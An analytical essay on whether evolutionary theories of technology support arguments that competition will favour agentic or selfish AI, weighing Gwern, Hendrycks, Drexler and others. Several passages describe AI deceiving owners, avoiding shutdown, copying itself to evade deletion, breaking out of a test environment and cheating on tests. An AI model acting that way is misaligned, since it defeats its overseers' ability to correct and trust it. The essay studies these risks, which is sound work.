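# Does the evolutionary theory of technology support selection arguments for agentic AI?

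## What the argument claims and what evolution requires

Selection arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) begin with competition. Companies compete for customers, armed forces compete with one another, and each adopts the AI systems that help it win. If systems that act on their own do better than systems that wait for a person, they will become common, whatever anyone intends. Some writers expect the same pressure to continue until it produces AI that serves itself. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, trace comparisons between machines and evolving organisms to 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the idea more precise by basing it on the conditions that biologists use to define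 natural selection.

Testing the argument requires knowing what kind of AI is expected to result from competition and what properties a population must have for natural selection to act on it.

### Autonomy, goals and selfishness

Writers draw three different conclusions from competition. The most modest is that AI will become more autonomous, meaning that it will do more without a person approving each step. A bank's fraud filter that blocks thousands of card payments an hour without a clerk reviewing any of them is highly autonomous in this sense.

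A stronger conclusion is that AI will pursue open-ended goals. Goal-directedness is how far a system plans and adapts to reach an outcome as circumstances change. For example, a system is strongly goal-directed if a company tells it to lower shipping costs over the coming year and it divides the work into parts, bargains with carriers and finds another route when a port closes.

The argument alarms people because it concludes that selection favours selfish AI. Evolutionary theorists call behaviour selfish if it spreads or preserves an entity's own information at others' expense, whether or not the entity intends this. For example, a program would be selfish in this sense if it copied itself to a second server before its owner could delete it.

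None of these properties entails the next. The fraud filter acts alone all day without planning, since it only compares a score with a threshold. The shipping system could plan a year ahead and still need a manager to sign every contract. Researchers who classify AI agents distinguish the two properties for this reason. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy and goal complexity on separate scales from 0 to 5. A system at the top of the autonomy scale performs all its tasks without oversight, while one at the top of the goal complexity scale can generate its own goals and interpret vague instructions. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) likewise distinguishes independent operation from goal persistence, the tendency to keep pursuing a goal by new means when the old ones fail. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*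 (2025) includes an agent with more agency than another but less autonomy. On that account, requiring approval lowers a system's autonomy but doesn't change its capacity to form an intention and act on it.

The step from goals to selfishness is more contentious. The shipping system might do its work for a year and then let its owner replace it with a competitor's product. But Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that staying switched on and gathering resources help with nearly any goal, so a capable goal-directed system will tend to do both unless its designers prevent it. If this thesis, known as instrumental convergence, is right, goal-directedness does make self-preservation likely. However, the thesis doesn't depend on competition or selection, so a writer who uses it to get from goals to self-preservation is no longer making a selection argument. Boudry and Friederich set it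 aside as a separate line of argument.

Hendrycks notes that selfishness in the evolutionary sense does not entail seeking power, or even individual self-preservation. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish in this sense because it spreads the information it shares with its relatives. He also counts as selfish an AI that automates a task and leaves people without jobs. By that standard, many successful labour-saving machines have been selfish, though none of them resisted its owner. Evidence that AI will be selfish in this broad sense is therefore easy to find, but it gives little reason to expect a program to escape to a second server.

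### Tools and agents

Writers usually discuss the first two properties together by contrasting tools with agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the idea of a "tool" AI in 2011, using Google Maps as his example. Google Maps considers several routes, scores each by such things as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver decides whether to take it. According to Karnofsky, both tools and agents calculate which action would most increase some quantity, and they differ only in the next step, when a tool displays the answer and an agent carries it out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that predicts agents will prevail, quotes him at length.

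Tool AI only gives information or proposals, and a person decides whether to act on them. Agentic AI takes actions toward a goal over many steps with little human approval. Most systems lie somewhere between these two extremes. At level 1 of the autonomy scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose, a system performs one automated task while a person directly oversees everything else. At level 3 it does most of the work but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at level 4 it works alone only in some circumstances. They also measure efficacy, which is how much a system can change its surroundings, and illustrate it by comparing a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions.

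A system's place on the scale depends on its users as well as its engineers. A driver who follows every direction without checking the map lets the software make decisions that are formally his. The same trained model can also answer questions in one product and operate a computer in another, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect its profile to vary enormously with the tools that developers attach to it. So "agentic" usually describes a deployment, meaning a model at work in a particular setting, and only sometimes the model itself. This distinction affects any count of agents.

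### Lewontin's conditions

The standard statement of what natural selection needs comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. It has three parts:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ.
2. Differing success: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in the contribution they make to later generations.

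Lewontin's later versions of the third condition require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) points out that success itself need not be inherited. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer brings any advantage.

These conditions apply widely because Lewontin specified so little. He named no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for cultural inheritance. He also did not specify why some variants leave more descendants than others. Scarcity is not required, since two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will evolve as a population if one of them divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that variants need not arise at random. If they arise already directed toward what works, natural selection still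 occurs but may explain less of the result. He also sees no need to separate natural from artificial selection, since the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology.

Lewontin's conditions therefore hold for AI even if foresighted engineers produce every variant and buyers with definite wishes choose every survivor. Boudry and Friederich make this the centre of their reply to Hendrycks. They grant that AI systems vary, that new ones resemble old ones and that some spread more than others, but they deny that anything follows about selfishness, because it matters a great deal who is choosing and what they are choosing for. They seem plainly right about this. Hendrycks himself observes that car designs and musical genres also meet Lewontin's conditions, and he does not claim that everything that evolves is dangerous.

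Asking how closely a case resembles textbook examples of evolution is more useful than asking whether it meets the conditions. Godfrey-Smith later proposed a way to do this in a 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places evolving populations in "Darwinian spaces" whose dimensions measure that resemblance. One dimension is the fidelity of copying. Selection can build on an improvement only if descendants keep it, though perfect copying would produce nothing new to select. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning whether a small change in design usually makes a small difference to success. Small changes can gradually improve a population on a smooth landscape, but most of them reduce success on a rugged one. A third is how far success depends on an individual's intrinsic traits. An animal may survive because its long limbs help it outrun predators,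 or because lightning happens to miss it. Software can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Internet Explorer, for example, spread partly because Microsoft kept users from removing it.

Even some organisms are far from the centre of this space. Slime moulds, for example, have no clear divide between generations. Most computer viruses are also far from the centre, because they multiply without mutating. Boudry and Friederich place AI some distance from the centre too, because developers borrow improvements from one another, sometimes replace a design wholesale, and have some idea beforehand of what a change will do.

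This matters more for the conclusion that AI will be selfish than for the conclusion that it will be autonomous. A buyer with foresight can favour autonomy as effectively as natural selection could, by paying for it. The inference to selfishness is weaker because it relies on what natural selection has done to wild animals and parasites, which are close to paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution.

### Selection and redesign in the Price equation

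A population can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still not change. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealthier individuals have more offspring and children resemble their parents in wealth, but children also tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. The downward drift cancels the advantage exactly, and the new generation looks like the old one. To handle such cases one needs an account that keeps the drift separate from the selection, and George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, supplied it around 1970:

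Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

- z is the value of some trait in each member of the parent population, z̄ is its average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to descendants.
- w is the number of descendants a member leaves, known as its fitness, and w̄ is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w × z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants.
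- Δz is the difference between a member's own trait value and the average among its descendants.
- E means the average over all parents. Multiplying Δz by w gives more weight to members with many descendants.

The proof only requires calculating averages. A parent has w descendants with an average trait value of z + Δz, so the average over all descendants is E(w × (z + Δz)) / w̄. Subtracting z̄ and collecting terms gives the equation. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance term selection and the other term transmission. In technology, the transmission term mostly reflects changes people make to a line of products as they pass it on, so "redesign part" is a better name for it.

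In an invented population of 100 AI deployments, 40 are agentic (z = 1) and 60 are tools (z = 0), so the average of z is the agentic share. Each agentic deployment leaves 1.5 copies on average, and each tool leaves one. Engineers then rebuild a quarter of the tools' copies as agents.

| | Parents | Copies per parent | Descendants before redesign | Descendants after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
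| Agentic (z = 1) | 40 | 1.5 | 60 | 75 |
| Tools (z = 0) | 60 | 1 | 60 | 45 |
| Agentic share | 40% | | 50% | 62.5% |

Average fitness is 120/100, or 1.2. The covariance is 0.6 − (1.2 × 0.4) = 0.12, and dividing by 1.2 gives 0.10, so selection alone raises the agentic share from 40% to 50%. For redesign, 60 of the 100 parents have w = 1 and Δz = 0.25. Averaging w × Δz over all 100 parents gives 0.15, and dividing by 1.2 gives 0.125. Selection and redesign together raise the share to 62.5%, with redesign contributing 12.5 of the 22.5 percentage points.

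Selection by itself eliminated no tools. There were still 60 afterward, but they made up a smaller share of a larger population. A technology's share can therefore fall even if nobody stops using it.

If both kinds left one copy each and engineers turned a sixth of the tools into agents, the agentic share would again go from 40% to 50%, but without selection. If agents instead kept their advantage in copying, but cautious firms turned a fifth of the agents' descendants back into tools, the share would stay at 40%. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, used simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations to show that different processes can produce the same trend. Songs became simpler in all three cases: when learners preferred singers of simple songs, when they chose whom to copy at random but forgot the difficult passages, and when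 they preferred virtuosos but forgetting outweighed the preference. The three curves look almost identical, so nobody could work out from a rising share of AI agents alone how much selection was going on.

The equation divides a change that has already happened into two parts, so it does not predict anything either. The division also depends on which products count as descendants of which. When a firm adds agentic features to its chatbot after watching a rival succeed, an observer may record a redesign of the firm's own line or a new copy of the rival's. That choice changes the size of each part but not the total. A large redesign part does not rule out a role for competition, since firms may redesign their products because they fear losing customers. It does mean that the change came about through someone's decision about what to build, and people can consider danger as well as profit when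 they make such decisions.

### Levels of selection

One could count things other than the deployments in the example. According to Gardner, any claim about selection has to specify the unit, the population in which the units compete, the trait, and the measure of success. For AI, the unit might be a trained model, which developers adapt or imitate; a product, which customers buy or abandon; a firm, which grows or goes bankrupt; or a state, which can lose a war or have its methods copied by its neighbours.

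Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin described mutant particles inside the cells of the mould *Aspergillus* that crowd out the normal ones, although a mould left with only mutant particles dies. Similarly, a trading agent that takes enormous risks might beat its rivals in every internal comparison, spread to every desk, and then ruin the bank. Price's covariance allows for this because it splits into a part within groups and a part between them, and the two can have opposite signs. Lewontin also warned in 1970 that biologists had more than enough theory about selection above and below the individual but almost no direct evidence for it. Claims about the selection of firms and states call for the same caution. Selection of behaviour during training, when an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers toward higher-scoring behaviour, is a different process from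 selection by markets, which acts on systems that developers have already built.

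## The case that competition favours AI agents, premise by premise

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts from competition and concludes that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. Hendrycks also starts from competition, but concludes that the most influential AI systems will be selfish. That conclusion requires several more premises, which have the least evidence.

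### Why agents might displace tools

Gwern's argument has six steps:

1. People want results, and advice is only a substitute. A driver wants to be at her destination, and good directions are second best.
2. A person who must approve each action slows a system down, and the handicap grows as the AI improves.
3. Agents are therefore worth more than tools.
4. The methods by which a system learns to act also let it choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and how to improve its own design.
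5. Agents will therefore be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful.
6. Users of agents will outcompete users of tools on both counts, so a world that relies on tools is unstable.

The premises about results and delay support autonomy, in the sense of letting a system act without asking for approval. They apply as much to a simple fraud filter as to a system that plans a year ahead. The premise about learning supports greater capability and perhaps goal-directedness. None of the six premises implies that an agent will preserve or copy itself in ways that harm its owner.

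### The human as the slow step

The claim about delay relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when part of it speeds up. If a person takes up a fraction h of the total time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large s becomes, the whole can never speed up by more than a factor of 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so h is 0.5 and even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double the system's speed.

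By the same arithmetic, the pressure to remove people increases as programs get faster. Suppose a person and a program each take ten seconds over a decision. Removing the person cuts the total from 20 seconds to ten, which doubles the speed. If a better program needs only one second, removing the person cuts the total from 11 seconds to one, which makes the decision 11 times as fast, even though the person is no slower than before. Gwern expects firms at that point to accept an AI that is worse than the person in many respects, provided it is fast or cheap enough.

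Amdahl's law describes how long a single decision takes, but many firms care more about how many decisions they can make in a day. An insurer can have 100 people review claims in parallel, or have people review only one claim in fifty. Approval also adds little delay when another step is much slower. If a board takes a month to approve a factory that needs three years to build, it adds less than 3% to the total time. So the argument is strong for trading or for defending a network against an automated attack, and weak for building factories, at least until AI speeds up construction too.

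Gwern names other obstacles to adoption: unusual situations, regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the danger that many copies will fail together, as they would if someone hacked a fleet of drones. He expects these to slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in places, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

### Can an agent do worse than a tool?

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always limit itself to communicating. The tool's possible strategies are therefore a subset of the agent's, so the agent's best strategy can't be worse than the tool's, and it can be better where acting helps.

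The proof is valid, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. A customer gets whatever strategy training produced, and the agent's larger set of strategies contains more bad ones as well as more good ones. Gwern partly acknowledges this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and will operate long enough to make up for the losses from experimenting.

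The proof also leaves out the risk of having an option that goes unused. An assistant with access to a company's bank account is a target for thieves even on days when it makes no payments. A tool without access can't empty the account, even if someone manipulates its recommendations. The company may reasonably choose the tool for that certainty, even if it is somewhat slower.

The costs of errors, checking and liability fit into a simple comparison. Let c be the cost of having a person check one action, e the system's error rate, d the share of errors that the checker catches, and L the loss from an error. Dropping the check saves c and loses e × d × L on average, so it pays when

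c > e × d × L

Suppose it costs $5 to have a person check an action, the system makes one serious error in 100 actions, and the checker catches 80% of them. Dropping the check then saves money if an error costs less than $625. A shop would save money by letting the system issue $40 refunds alone, but a bank would do better to have someone approve a $100,000 transfer. If the error rate falls to one in 1,000, the threshold rises to $6,250 and many more actions fall below it.

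Liability affects L, which for the firm includes the damages and fines it expects to pay. A firm that can leave the losses to its customers or the public will stop checking too early. The checker's skill affects d, and checking becomes less worthwhile as d falls. Gwern observes that overseers lose their skills when they rarely intervene, like drivers who follow satellite navigation, and he argues from chess that they can add more errors than they remove.

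Competition should therefore favour autonomy task by task, beginning where mistakes do little harm and can be undone. How far it goes will depend on error rates and the law, and we can't determine either by comparing sets of strategies.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's case that agents learn better draws on research into systems that make choices at several levels. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. A training program can choose which examples the network learns from, and a search program can choose the network's design. At the outermost level, a system can try things in an environment and learn from the results.

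A program that chooses its own data can need far fewer labels. Suppose it has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where "safe" changes to "unsafe", and a person will label any point it selects. With randomly chosen points, it needs on the order of 1,000 labels to find the boundary to within a thousandth. If it always picks the middle of the remaining interval, it needs about ten, because each label halves the interval. Experience gained by acting can also cover situations missing from human records. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

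But most of these choices have nothing to do with acting without a person's approval. A translation program that gives certain words more weight still only displays a translation. AlphaGo had to act to learn, but the finished program could suggest moves to a human player. The evidence gives developers good reason to let systems act during training, but it doesn't show that a customer gets a better product by letting the trained system act without approval.

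YouTube is a better example of competition favouring goal-directedness. According to Gwern, it replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the consequences of its choices. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and credited the new system's ability to account for the later effects of its recommendations. YouTube, under commercial pressure, chose the system that could steer its users over time. Both systems only recommended videos, so the new one had no more authority to act than the old one.

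Training may also produce goal-directedness that nobody requested. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI tends to become more "driven" as developers train it to be more effective, and that they can't turn it back into a docile tool just by wanting to. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Another is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the answers that the tests expected.

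These cases show that rewarding results can produce persistence and rule-breaking against the developer's wishes. But the immediate cause was the training algorithm. Competition between companies contributes indirectly, by rewarding developers who train models for difficult tasks.

### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks bases his conclusion on two main claims: that evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. These claims and the story he tells to illustrate them contain eight premises. The last column shows what each premise would support if true.

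| | Premise | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variation: there will be many AI agents, with different goals and constraints | Nothing specific |
| 2 | Retention: new agents will resemble earlier ones | Nothing specific |
| 3 | Differential fitness: some agents will spread more than others | Nothing specific |
| 4 | Competition leads companies and states to remove oversight | Autonomy |
| 5 | They go on to delegate vague, open-ended tasks | Goal-directedness |
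| 6 | Agents with weaker side-constraints outperform the rest | Selfishness toward outsiders |
| 7 | Agents that deceive, seek power and avoid shutdown spread further | Selfishness toward owners too |
| 8 | Safety measures can't cancel these advantages | Selfishness |

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions, which both car designs and AI meet, so the case that competition favours AI agents depends on the other five. Hendrycks points out that retention holds even when a company trains a model from scratch, because the company reuses network designs, data and training environments.

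Hendrycks expects oversight to disappear gradually. People check an AI's work carefully at first, then stop for the sake of efficiency after months or years without needing to correct it. In the comparison above, their estimate of e has fallen, which is sensible if errors are frequent and small. But a firm learns much less from a good year about a disaster that occurs once in 20 years, so competition could lead firms to drop checks that were worth keeping. Firms may come to give AIs open-ended tasks in the same gradual way. A company whose AI has written successful advertisements from detailed instructions for a year may simply ask it for a new campaign, and later give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. This part of the argument seems plausible, and it doesn't depend on an analogy with wild animals.

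The premise about side-constraints, the rules that limit how an agent may pursue its goal, has the same logic as Gwern's proof. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to an agent told "don't break the law", and more. Hendrycks infers that the first agent will generally do better, even if it seldom uses the extra options. As with Gwern's proof, the reply is that extra options can have downsides. If a crime earns a firm g, and the firm expects to be caught with probability q and fined F, the crime pays only when g exceeds q × F. Regulators can therefore change which kind of agent does better by raising q or F.

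An agent that evades its company's taxes harms the public and enriches its owner. It may be selfish in the evolutionary sense, since its profits help it spread, but it is still doing what its owner wants. Predicting that agents will act against the people who deploy them requires further premises.

Hendrycks compares two AIs, one simple to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be disruptive. The entangled one is more likely to survive, even if it has no intention of doing so. Offices keep old payroll systems in the same way, because replacing them is inconvenient. This kind of survival is therefore weak evidence of danger, since payroll systems persist without any intent to harm the people who use them.

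Hendrycks has a stronger reason to expect deception. People often can't see how an AI achieves its results, so they judge it by the results alone. They will then copy whichever AI appears most successful, even if it uses methods they would reject if they knew about them. This could favour AI that deceives its owners even if every owner wants an honest one. The argument depends on the empirical claims that dishonest methods bring better apparent results, that they regularly escape detection, and that the next system inherits them.

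Hendrycks also considers whether evolution might favour kindness toward people, as it has favoured cooperation among many animals. He argues that reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer, and that favouritism toward relatives would lead AIs to help one another. The argument is persuasive for AIs that reproduce without human help, but as long as people decide which systems to copy, an AI's fitness depends heavily on how useful it is to them.

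His claim that safety measures will fail rests mainly on competition. He imagines a war in which giving AI more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, while refusing means certain defeat. Leaders who fully understood the risk might still accept it. He also gives artificial selection little weight, because people under competitive pressure choose what helps them compete.

Hendrycks concludes that since AI meets the conditions for evolution, only the intensity of selection remains in question. That question matters a great deal, because if selection is weak, developers can remove dangerous traits through redesign faster than competition spreads them.

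### Designs without agency

The best reply to both arguments would be a design that provides most of the benefits of agents without their dangers. The simplest candidate is Karnofsky's tool AI, which displays its answer instead of acting on it. In passages Gwern quotes, Karnofsky argues that programmers can set up most software this way and that such a tool has no reason to trick its user. He expects a very capable one to be "extraordinarily useful", even for working out how to make agents safe.

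There are two difficulties. First, a displayed answer can still do harm, because a summary may omit a drawback that the user would have cared about. Software that only makes suggestions can also learn to influence the people who receive them, as the YouTube system shows. Second, if a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by changing the last step, a competitor can turn it back just as easily. Karnofsky's design shows that powerful tools are possible, but it gives nobody a reason to keep them as tools.

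Drexler (2019) gives a more ambitious account of how advanced AI could develop in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects general intelligence to take the form of a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and medical advice, along with the service of developing new ones. Some of these might be agents, but they would be one class of product among others and wouldn't drive progress.

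Drexler also makes a selection argument. Developers constantly compare versions of a system on some task, discard the poor performers and build on the good ones. They therefore select for performance on that task, within limits of time and resources. Drexler argues that goals bounded in this way don't naturally lead a system to seek power or preserve itself. He and Hendrycks both think that versions compete, but they disagree about which traits this competition favours.

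Drexler proposes scoring advice by what would happen if the client followed it, so that persuading the client to follow it does not raise the system's score. He admits that competition may still favour "perversely appealing messages".

Drexler also calls the arguments for giving AI strategic control "surprisingly weak". He argues that a missile defence may have to react in seconds, but the decision to go to war can take longer, and advisory systems could give leaders excellent options to consider "at a human pace". Amdahl's law supports him as long as strategic decisions are few and slow to execute, because human deliberation then takes up only a small share of the total time. That share grows, and his argument weakens, if AI shortens execution from months to hours.

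The most serious problem for Drexler is demand for open-ended work. Some customers will want an AI that they can tell to make money and then ignore, and no list of bounded services quite matches that. Developers have also moved away from the separate, specialised systems that his account brings to mind, and now train one general model and adapt it to many tasks. They can still give such a model bounded tasks, but the limits then depend on how people deploy it, and a customer can loosen them.

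The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but disputes Gwern's claim about intelligence. He thinks tools and agents specialise. In his view, training a very large model to make predictions from a fixed body of data is the most efficient known way to turn computation into intelligence, and light adaptation then makes the model useful for a particular purpose. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 went into this predictive training. That figure is out of date because developers have since devoted much more computation to reinforcement learning. Barak's example still shows that a system can become highly capable without choosing its own data or acting in the world.

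If Barak is right that prediction supplies most of the intelligence and that the adaptation takes little effort, then turning a tool into an agent also takes little effort. His view therefore weakens Gwern's premise about learning, but it also gives less reason to hope that tools will prevail, because firms could more easily act on the premise about delay.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system that would remain non-agentic even if it became very capable. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories that explain observed data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Its training rewards accurate explanation, regardless of any effect the system has on the world. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, the system can answer as if it didn't exist. The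 researchers argue that it could also design scientific experiments without being an agent, and that more computing power would make it safer and more accurate.

The system has three proposed uses: assisting human scientists, helping to develop more advanced AI safely, and acting as a guardrail. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

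The guardrail has the best commercial prospects, because it doesn't have to outcompete agents. It could take over the checking that slows people down, so a firm could keep most of an agent's speed and avoid some of its errors. In the comparison above, it would lower c and might raise d. It would also make selfish behaviour harder and give agents more autonomy, since fewer actions would wait for a person. Competition could therefore favour both autonomy and restraint, if the guardrail works and costs little.

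Bengio and colleagues recommend their design as a precaution, without predicting that competition will favour it, and they warn that competitive pressure makes developers less careful. So their proposal is compatible with Gwern's account of incentives. It adds an option that companies might adopt and governments might require.

### Tool World and Agent World

How large is the incentive to build agents? Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World" AI only assists people. In "Agent World" it can replace them and eventually replicate itself. Output in each economy depends on capital, technology and labour:

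Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

- Y is output, K is physical capital and A is the level of technology.
- α determines how much capital contributes to output. Sytsma sets it at 0.35.
- L is the number of human workers and N the number of AI agents.
- ω is the number of human workers that one agent equals, from 1 to 10.

Research works similarly. Tools raise each human researcher's output by 10% to 90%, while each AI agent does the work of one to 20 researchers. The number of agents grows with investment in computing, and research raises A over time.

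Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. On average, Tool World grew by 2.0% a year and Agent World by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for an economy without AI. By 2045 Agent World's output was 3.55 times as large on average. Tool World did better than Agent World in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

A few runs with explosive growth pull up the average. The median gap in growth was 2.6 percentage points a year, which over 20 years would make Agent World about 1.65 times as large. That is still a large difference, but it is less than half the headline figure.

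The direction of the result follows largely from the assumptions, as Sytsma says. Population growth limits labour in Tool World but not in Agent World. The model assumes that agents substitute perfectly for people and are never less productive than the average worker, that developers have worked out how to make agents safe, and that the economy adjusts without friction. The gap between the two worlds depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support. Sytsma varies this number a thousandfold because there is no direct evidence for it.

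Sytsma also estimates that, for Tool World to be as attractive as Agent World up to 2045, its safety and other unmodelled benefits would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He regards the lower figure as a modest price for choosing Tool World if that prevents a catastrophe. But getting agents that can replicate themselves one year sooner is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, which gives governments and investors a strong reason to hurry.

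The model is less informative about selection because it compares whole economies and includes neither rival countries nor strategic competition. A company deciding whether to adopt agents considers whether they will help it beat its competitors. It might adopt them to take customers from its rivals even if the economy gained nothing, or decline to adopt them because its customers would receive most of the benefit.

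One result suggests that the pressure may not be steady. Growth rose only slightly in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but rose sharply when they made up more than 90%. If real economies behave like this, the largest gains come only after many small ones. Competition responds to the next gain, so it might push only weakly toward Agent World at first.

### The premises that evidence can test

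The case for autonomy needs little more than customers or commanders who gain from speed and low cost. The case for selfishness also needs harmful traits to arise, persist and escape the notice of the people who choose. The history of technology bears on four of these premises:

1. **Where variants come from.** Designers with foresight can leave out a dangerous trait before anyone sells the product. They can't if the trait appears unnoticed.
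2. **What is inherited.** Selfishness can build up over generations only if new systems acquire it from old ones. A developer who copies a rival's successful feature may leave the rival's bad habits behind.
3. **Who selects.** A buyer who can see a harm and has to pay for it will avoid it. Selfish systems do better when the buyer can't detect the harm, when someone else bears it, or when systems spread without anyone choosing them.
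4. **How hard markets and wars select.** If cautious companies and armies usually survive, they can afford to keep people in charge. If a small disadvantage soon ruins them, they can't.

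## Variation: blind mutation or deliberate design

*The industrial evolution* (Ziman, 1996) compares bicycles displayed by date in a technology museum with the stone axes in an archaeology museum and the fossil horses in a natural history museum. The three sequences look alike, with each item somewhat like the one before, but their causes may differ. Horses changed through genetic mutations, which occur regardless of what a horse needs, whereas people altered bicycles on purpose, expecting them to ride better.

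*Transition Processes in Technological Systems* treats the deliberate design of variations as a key difference between engineering and biology. Boudry and Friederich think direction by intelligent agents is the most important way in which AI development is likely to depart from textbook Darwinian evolution. Such direction relies on foresight, and the evidence from older technologies is that inventors foresee some things well and others hardly at all.

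### How much inventors foresee

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that every real gain in knowledge comes from "blind variation and selective retention", in which people try things and keep what works. An inventor's trials are blind in this sense if they are no more likely to fall where the solution lies than anywhere else. Blind trials don't have to be random. A ship's radar sweeps the horizon in a regular pattern, but the sweep is blind because its direction at any moment doesn't depend on where the other ships are.

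Campbell knew that people take shortcuts. An engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold without building it. He argued that the formula is itself the product of earlier trials, and that the engineer still has to search among possible designs in thought. But if foresight counts as the stored results of trial and error, almost nothing an engineer does could be evidence against the theory, and the theory no longer implies anything about whether today's engineers can anticipate a fault.

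The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti applied Campbell's idea to cases where historians can check it against the record. In the early 1930s several American aircraft designers adopted landing gear that retracted in flight, which reduced drag but added weight and complication. John Northrop kept fixed wheels inside streamlined covers, and his aeroplanes competed well. Retractable gear won once aeroplanes flew fast enough for the reduction in drag to outweigh the added weight and complication. Vincenti concluded that designers at the time had no way of knowing this outcome, obvious as it looks in hindsight. Their choices were blind in this sense, even though they understood the problem and had good reasons for what they did.

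The Wright brothers had more foresight. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, use them to illustrate invention by analogy. The brothers thought of flying as similar to cycling, where the rider has to actively control the machine. They got the idea of controlling roll with the wing tips from birds and the idea of warping the wings from windmill vanes, and they demonstrated warping with a twisted cardboard box. Many of their rivals never identified control as the problem. The analogies ruled out most possible aeroplanes before anybody built one but did not settle the details, so the brothers still tested well over a hundred small wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

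The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to make things. He argues that people can have a working technique without knowing why it works, but they will then waste much of their effort on dead ends when they try to improve it. They waste less as their knowledge of nature widens. On this view, the degree to which variation is blind differs between fields and periods.

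A technology can nevertheless improve greatly while its makers understand very little. In an experiment at a French university, students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five, with five attempts each, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and their results. From the first student in a chain to the fifth, the average speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour, which closed some 70% of the gap to the fastest possible wheel. On a ten-question test of predicting which of two wheels would win, the first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5.

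In another 14 chains the students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights lie from the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass is. Most of the inherited theories covered only one of these factors, and students who received such a theory mainly tried wheels that fitted it. They ended up with a better understanding of that factor and a worse understanding of the other.

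The students did not vary their designs blindly in Campbell's sense, because they mostly tried settings that a sensible person would expect to work. The task was also easy by engineering standards, with only two factors to discover and an exact measurement after every attempt. The experiment therefore supports a position between Campbell's view and the ordinary picture of the inventor. People who follow rough intuition and keep the best result so far can reach a nearly optimal design that nobody understands. This should worry AI developers somewhat, because they too can improve what they measure without knowing what else they have changed.

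### Combining old parts

Evolutionary theories of technology have become more prominent since the 1980s, according to Brey (2008). In one of the best known, the historian George Basalla argued in 1988 that every new artefact descends from an earlier one. Barbed wire, for instance, imitated the thorny hedges that American farmers had planted to contain their cattle. Mokyr applies the idea to techniques, which people pass on with modifications and choose among. Both accounts leave room for deliberate improvement, since a farmer who twists barbs into a wire to contain his cattle is still modifying something that exists.

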